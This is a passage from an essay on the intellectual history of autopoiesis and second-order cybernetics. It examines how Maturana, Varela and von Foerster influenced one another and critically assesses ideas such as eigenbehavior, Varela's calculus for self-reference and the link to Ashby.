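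These efforts had some success, at least among cyberneticians. In *Francisco Varela a working memory*, Ranulph Glanville describes meeting Varela at a conference on systems research in 1977, when Glanville had just finished his doctorate. Varela was about the same age and already, in Glanville's words, "the bright young star" of second-order cybernetics. Glanville admits that this was partly why he wanted to work with him.

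### Institutions, families and societies

Autopoiesis later spread well beyond biology, but von Foerster's work on the paper, the report and the magazine did not start this on its own. Stafford Beer had proposed the most ambitious extension in his preface, written in 1972, before any of them appeared. Maturana and Varela had left open whether human societies are biological systems, but Beer was sure that they are and thought the book proved it. He argued that any social institution is autopoietic because it survives, and can change its whole appearance and even its apparent purpose in doing so. He did not much care whether people called an institution "alive", as long as they accepted that it had "identity in the biological sense".

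Survival through change is weak evidence of autopoiesis. A whirlpool keeps its shape while all its water is replaced, but it doesn't produce the water. A bank may outlast all its clerks, but it hires them from outside rather than producing them as a cell produces enzymes. If its components are people, the bank fails the sixth step of the paper's test. It probably fails an earlier step too, because it is hard to say what its boundary is and which components form that boundary. Poyser raises the same problem with the boundary.

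Varela was already sceptical in 1972, and Beer acknowledged as much in the preface. In 1994 Varela explained his doubts more fully. He wrote that the network of production and the boundary have fairly precise meanings in autopoiesis, and he called it an abuse of language to turn the network into "interactions between people" and the cell membrane into the "edge" of a group. His examples were a large literature in family therapy and the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He had no objection to wider uses that kept the link with biology, such as the idea that living things have interpreted their surroundings since life began.

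The complaint fits Beer better than Luhmann, in whose theory social systems consist of communications rather than people. Each communication arises from earlier ones and leads to further ones. This gives the first half of the 1974 definition a reasonable social meaning, since a reply depends on a remark and a court ruling on earlier rulings. The second half is harder to apply because communications do not form a wall in space, so Luhmann can have a boundary only by giving the word another meaning. Sáez Rubilar objects that this move leaves out people's actions and separates communication from the living bodies that, for Varela, make it possible.

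Von Foerster had ties to this wider audience too. The Mental Research Institute in California, a well-known centre of family therapy, released a recording of his last public appearance, in 2002, in which he talked about Maturana. But these ties don't show that he arranged for that audience to take up autopoiesis. Maturana and Varela did more to bring this about, at least in Beer's case. They had asked him for the preface, and they kept it in the English edition of 1980, where his claim about institutions comes before their definition of a living system.

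## What autopoiesis and second-order cybernetics took from each other

Von Foerster was one of the first readers outside Chile to put autopoiesis to a new use. He wanted a science that could include the person doing it, and Maturana and Varela's work helped him. Most of the talks and papers in which he used their work are in his essay collection *Understanding Understanding* (2003). Comparing the dates of these pieces with those of the Chilean texts helps to show which ideas the men took from each other and which each already had.

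### A listener for the observer

In "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", a conference talk published in 1979, von Foerster named Maturana's sentence "Anything said is said by an observer" "Humberto Maturana's Theorem Number One". He added a corollary under his own name: "Anything said is said to an observer." The corollary adds a second person to Maturana's speaker, and a language that connects the two. Von Foerster regarded two such people as the smallest possible society. He compared observers, language and society to the chicken, the egg and the rooster, because none of them can come first.

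Strictly speaking, this is not a corollary, since a remark can have a speaker without a listener. The listener was also already in Maturana's 1970 essay, which immediately goes on to say that the observer speaks to another observer, who may be himself. Von Foerster had been thinking about a second person since before he met Maturana. In a talk in Chicago in May 1959, he imagined people who each claim to be the only real thing in the world. He then adopted the rule that a claim fails if two people can each make it separately but not together. Solipsism fails by that rule, which leaves the two people with a world they share.

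Von Foerster added the ethical claim that if every description has an author and an audience, the author is responsible for it. He attacked the scientific rule that an observer's properties must stay out of the description, arguing that someone without the ability to observe and describe would have nothing to report. He complained that journal editors change "I observed that" to "It can be observed that", which hides the author behind an "it" that cannot be responsible for anything. He made the same complaint about people who say they only obeyed orders. Following Gordon Pask, he distinguished an observer who states a system's purpose from one who states his own purpose in dealing with it, and he wanted social scientists to be the second kind of observer.

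The demand for responsibility is reasonable, but it does not require the attack on objectivity. Von Foerster says that when Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. Yet if Mr X objects to two pictures in a gallery and walks past forty others, something about those two pictures must help explain his objection. A scientist can likewise take full responsibility for a measurement and still expect someone else to get the same number.

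### An organism that computes

The Chileans' influence on von Foerster is clearest in "Notes on an Epistemology for Living Things", which grew out of an address he gave in France on 7 September 1972. Its twelve propositions form a circle, with the last leading back to the first. Von Foerster starts from the everyday experience of a world full of objects and asks what makes something the same object after it has changed. Nobody can put a peeled apple beside the same apple unpeeled, but a person can compare the apple in view with the apple in memory. He concludes that objects result from such comparisons and are not the material that perception starts from.

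In his seventh proposition, von Foerster says that a living organism "computes the relations that maintain the organism's integrity". He credits the idea to Maturana and says that Maturana and Varela developed it further as autopoiesis. He dates their text to 1972, so he probably knew it as a manuscript. In the next proposition, he says that a theory of communication must not begin with words or messages, because it has to explain them. This resembles an argument Maturana made in 1970.

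Von Foerster illustrates "computing" with a desk calculator. Given 5 and 7, the calculator prints 12, but nobody who opened it would find a 12 among the wheels. Similarly, a person can say "These are my grandmother's spectacles" without having anything in the brain that looks like spectacles. Maturana makes much the same point with his example of builders who finish a house without ever having a plan of it.

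Von Foerster's translation of autopoiesis into computing leaves out self-production. Maturana and Varela required a living system to produce its own components, which rules out most machines. Von Foerster's organism computes relations, and he used "compute" for any operation that transforms or rearranges things, whether symbols or matter, so the word covers adding 5 and 7 as well as making a protein. He kept to this version at a later symposium, where, with Varela sitting beside him, he said that in his "computer language" autopoiesis was the organization that "computes its own organization". A definition of life needs the self-production requirement, though a theory of observers perhaps does not.

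### Halving and adding one

On 29 June 1976, von Foerster gave a paper in Geneva, "Objects: Tokens for (Eigen-)Behaviors", for the eightieth birthday of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children come to understand objects. The paper starts with a loop between sensation and movement. An animal's movements (m) change what it senses (s), so s = S(m), and what it senses changes how it moves, so m = M(s). Together these give s = S(M(s)), which means that sensation depends on itself through movement.

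Von Foerster asked what happens when such a loop runs many times. Sometimes it reaches a value that the operation no longer changes:

x = Op(x)

Mathematicians call a value that an operation leaves unchanged a fixed point. Von Foerster called it an eigenvalue, from the German *eigen*, "own", or an eigenbehavior when a way of behaving becomes stable. His simplest example is the operation "divide by two and add one", which leaves 2 unchanged. Applied repeatedly to 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and the results keep getting closer to 2. Each step halves the distance from 2, so the results approach 2 from any starting number. Starting from 1, for example, they are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875.

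Von Foerster thought that the objects people perceive are stable in the same way. A baby turns a ball over, squeezes it and drops it, and after many repetitions her movements and the sensations they bring fit together. "Ball" is then a name, or token, for that stable fit. The arithmetic supports part of this, because it shows that a loop can produce a constant value that was in neither the starting value nor any stored copy. A steady object in experience therefore does not require a steady picture of it in the brain.

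None of this shows that perception works this way. Von Foerster did not identify the operation in any nervous system, and not every operation settles. Repeatedly adding one, for instance, never does. In a 1993 lecture, he cited a "closure theorem" from Varela and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, according to which eigenbehaviors arise in every operationally closed system. Adding one is a counterexample to the theorem as he worded it, so the theorem must need conditions that he left out. He also pointed out in the lecture that the result does not reveal the operation. Repeatedly taking square roots leads from any positive number to 1, but so does taking fourth roots or tenth roots. So even if objects are eigenvalues, studying the objects will not show how the brain arrives at them.

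More seriously, the analogy leaves out the ball itself. In s = S(M(s)), the step from movement to sensation passes through the world. A ball pushes back when the baby squeezes it and a soap bubble bursts, so the loop settles differently. Piaget's scheme had separate entries for the subject and the object. Von Foerster merged them into a single operation and admitted that some detail was lost. Without that detail, a reader cannot judge how much the object contributes, so the formula does not support the idea that objects exist only in the subject's experience.

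Von Foerster also wanted to go beyond that idea. He argued that objects become objective when one subject supposes that there is another like himself, who corresponds to the listener in his corollary. He illustrated this with an operation that turns 2.445 into 0.464 and 0.464 back into 2.445. In a similar way, each person's stable behaviour can produce the other's. He called this "the origin of ethics", but it explains at most how people coordinate, which pickpockets working together also do.

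### A value for self-reference

A theory that includes its own author has to deal with statements that refer to themselves, and some of these are paradoxes. For example, if "I am a liar" is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Varela offered a way to handle such statements in *A Calculus for Self-Reference*, submitted in August 1974 and published in 1975. He extended the logic of George Spencer-Brown's *Laws of Form*, which von Foerster had reviewed in 1970.

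Spencer-Brown begins with the act of drawing a distinction, which creates a marked side and an unmarked side. Crossing the boundary leads from either side to the other. A logician can read "marked" as true, "unmarked" as false and crossing as "not". An expression can also refer to its own crossing, as in f = not f. Assigning either value to f then implies the other, so neither is consistent. Varela therefore added a third value, "autonomous", which crossing leaves unchanged.

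| p | not p | p or true | p or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false |
| autonomous | autonomous | true | autonomous |

With Varela's third value, the liar's sentence has a value and causes no contradiction. The third value also connects the calculus to von Foerster's arithmetic, because it gives "not" a fixed point. With only two values, "not" has none, and applying it repeatedly alternates between true and false forever.

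In a follow-up paper, *The Extended Calculus of Indications Interpreted as a Three-Valued Logic*, written in 1975 and published in 1979, Varela acknowledged the limits of his calculus. His truth tables are identical to those the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, so only the meaning of the third value and the underlying calculus are new. He also found it "highly unpalatable" that a statement could count as autonomous merely because it said another statement was. In *Mathematical Work of Francisco Varela*, the mathematician Louis Kauffman points out that Varela took autonomous states as an axiom, and argues that mathematicians can construct them instead. The calculus therefore lets logic include self-reference consistently but does not explain how anything becomes autonomous.

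Díaz (2026), in *A calculus for self-reference*, calls the implications of the calculus remarkable and attributes Gödel's incompleteness theorems, among other things, to an old habit of avoiding self-causation. But Gödel proved his first theorem by building a sentence that refers to itself. The theorem concerns systems strong enough for arithmetic, and adding a third truth value does not remove it.

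In "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", von Foerster named the calculus as one of two "conceptual pillars for a theory of the observer". The other was a calculus of infinite recursions, from a paper he had written with Paul Weston of the BCL. Varela connected the first calculus with biology, and called self-production in living things perhaps the most obvious case of a self-referential organization. According to *Francisco Varela a working memory*, Glanville believed that Varela meant the calculus to give such systems a mathematical basis.

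Even so, neither theory follows from the other. Autopoiesis is a claim about how cells produce themselves, and a chemist can check whether the processes in a given system make its membrane. Eigenbehavior is a property of repeated operations of any kind. Repeatedly halving a number and adding one settles at 2 without producing any components, and the liar's sentence is autonomous without being alive. Conversely, knowing that a bacterium makes its own membrane is not enough to determine whether its movements and sensations reach a stable pattern. Someone could describe a cell's organization as what stays the same when the cell's production acts on it, but they would need the chemistry to specify that operation and show that it has a fixed point.

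The two theories also use "closed" differently. In von Foerster's mathematics, an operation is closed if it can work on its own results. In autopoiesis, a system is closed in that its processes of production depend on one another, though food and energy still come in from outside.

### Who influenced whom?

Maturana said that he brought the idea of the nervous system's closure to Urbana, which his 1968 colour study supports, and that he gained an insight there about wholes and parts. The insight is harder to date, but it cannot have been complete by 1970, when he still ascribed a function to living systems. Maturana and von Foerster may also have shared an older source for the idea of closure. Von Foerster found it in a 1945 paper by McCulloch, with whom both men had worked. The paper's diagrams show nerve pathways that close through the environment.

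Varela credited von Foerster with introducing him to cybernetics. That introduction seems more relevant to the calculus than to autopoiesis, which grew out of Maturana's earlier work. The calculus builds on a book that von Foerster had reviewed, though Varela may have learned of it elsewhere.

Müller thinks that autopoiesis and second-order cybernetics stimulated each other rather than one deriving from the other, and that the Chileans' challenge probably enabled von Foerster to push ahead with second-order cybernetics. This is mostly right, but "stimulated" is too weak for the papers of 1972 and 1979, in which von Foerster openly borrowed a definition and a sentence. But he took eigenbehavior from mathematics and his reading of Piaget.

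Von Foerster gave a different account of how second-order cybernetics began. When an interviewer asked how it had come to him, he named the anthropologist Margaret Mead. He had edited a speech she gave, he thought in 1968, and titled it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" because he was struck that she spoke about cybernetics in a cybernetic way. If his date is right, the phrase goes back to about the time Maturana arrived, and the Chileans helped develop a project that already had another source.

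In *The Past-Future of Cybernetics*, Pangaro (2003) described the thinking of von Foerster, Pask and Maturana as "inextricably bound". Earlier in the talk, he had told his audience in Vienna that it was impossible to draw a line of influence from von Foerster to the other two, as he had set out to do. This should not be treated as a finding, because Pangaro explained that he was copying von Foerster's habit of opening a talk by denying its subject.

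In *Cybernetics in Chile*, Letelier calls the relationship a "symbiosis". The word suits the practical side, since both men gained from the relationship and each kept his own work, but it is less useful for explaining who had which idea. Letelier also describes the basic theme of *De máquinas y seres vivos* as the transfer of an idea from brain science to the networks of metabolism. Maturana and Varela worked out that transfer in Santiago.

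### Did autopoiesis rest on Ashby?

W. Ross Ashby, another member of the BCL, may also have influenced autopoiesis. Tom Froese and John Stewart argued in "Life After Ashby" (2010) that the theory took over Ashby's framework, including his view that the material a system is made of is irrelevant. If so, the theory could not easily explain what is special about living matter. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, replied that this reading relies on a few shared terms and a couple of references in early texts. When Maturana mentioned Ashby's ultrastable systems in 1970, for instance, he was writing about the nervous system, not the organism as a whole.

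Bich and Arnellos argue mainly that the two theories describe different kinds of system. Ashby's systems have fixed components that change from one state to another, as a thermostat's switch goes from off to on. The components of a cell break down, and the cell has to make new ones. Bich and Arnellos therefore conclude that production, the central idea of autopoiesis, has no place in Ashby's framework, and that autopoiesis needs a material whose parts can transform one another, as molecules do.

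They see closer relatives in the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who modelled metabolism as a closed set of processes, in Piaget, and in the embryologist Paul Weiss. Weiss defined a system as a whole that varies much less than its parts do:

V(whole) ≪ V(part A) + V(part B) + …

A cell fits this description, because it stays recognizably the same while its molecules come and go.

The reply refutes the claim that the two theories are the same, but it is weaker as a historical argument. Bich and Arnellos look for writers who resemble Maturana and Varela, and they accept that direct descent may be impossible to establish. Ashby and Maturana overlapped in Urbana, so Ashby may well have influenced how Maturana talked about machines and stability without supplying the idea of self-production.

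Bich and Arnellos agree with their opponents that the theory is too abstract and includes too little about thermodynamics, meaning the energy a cell needs to keep going. Villalobos and colleagues have since taken up that question in a 2022 paper on autopoiesis and thermodynamics, cited in *El legado de Humberto Maturana y Francisco Varela*, a University of Chile volume on the theory in the twenty-first century.
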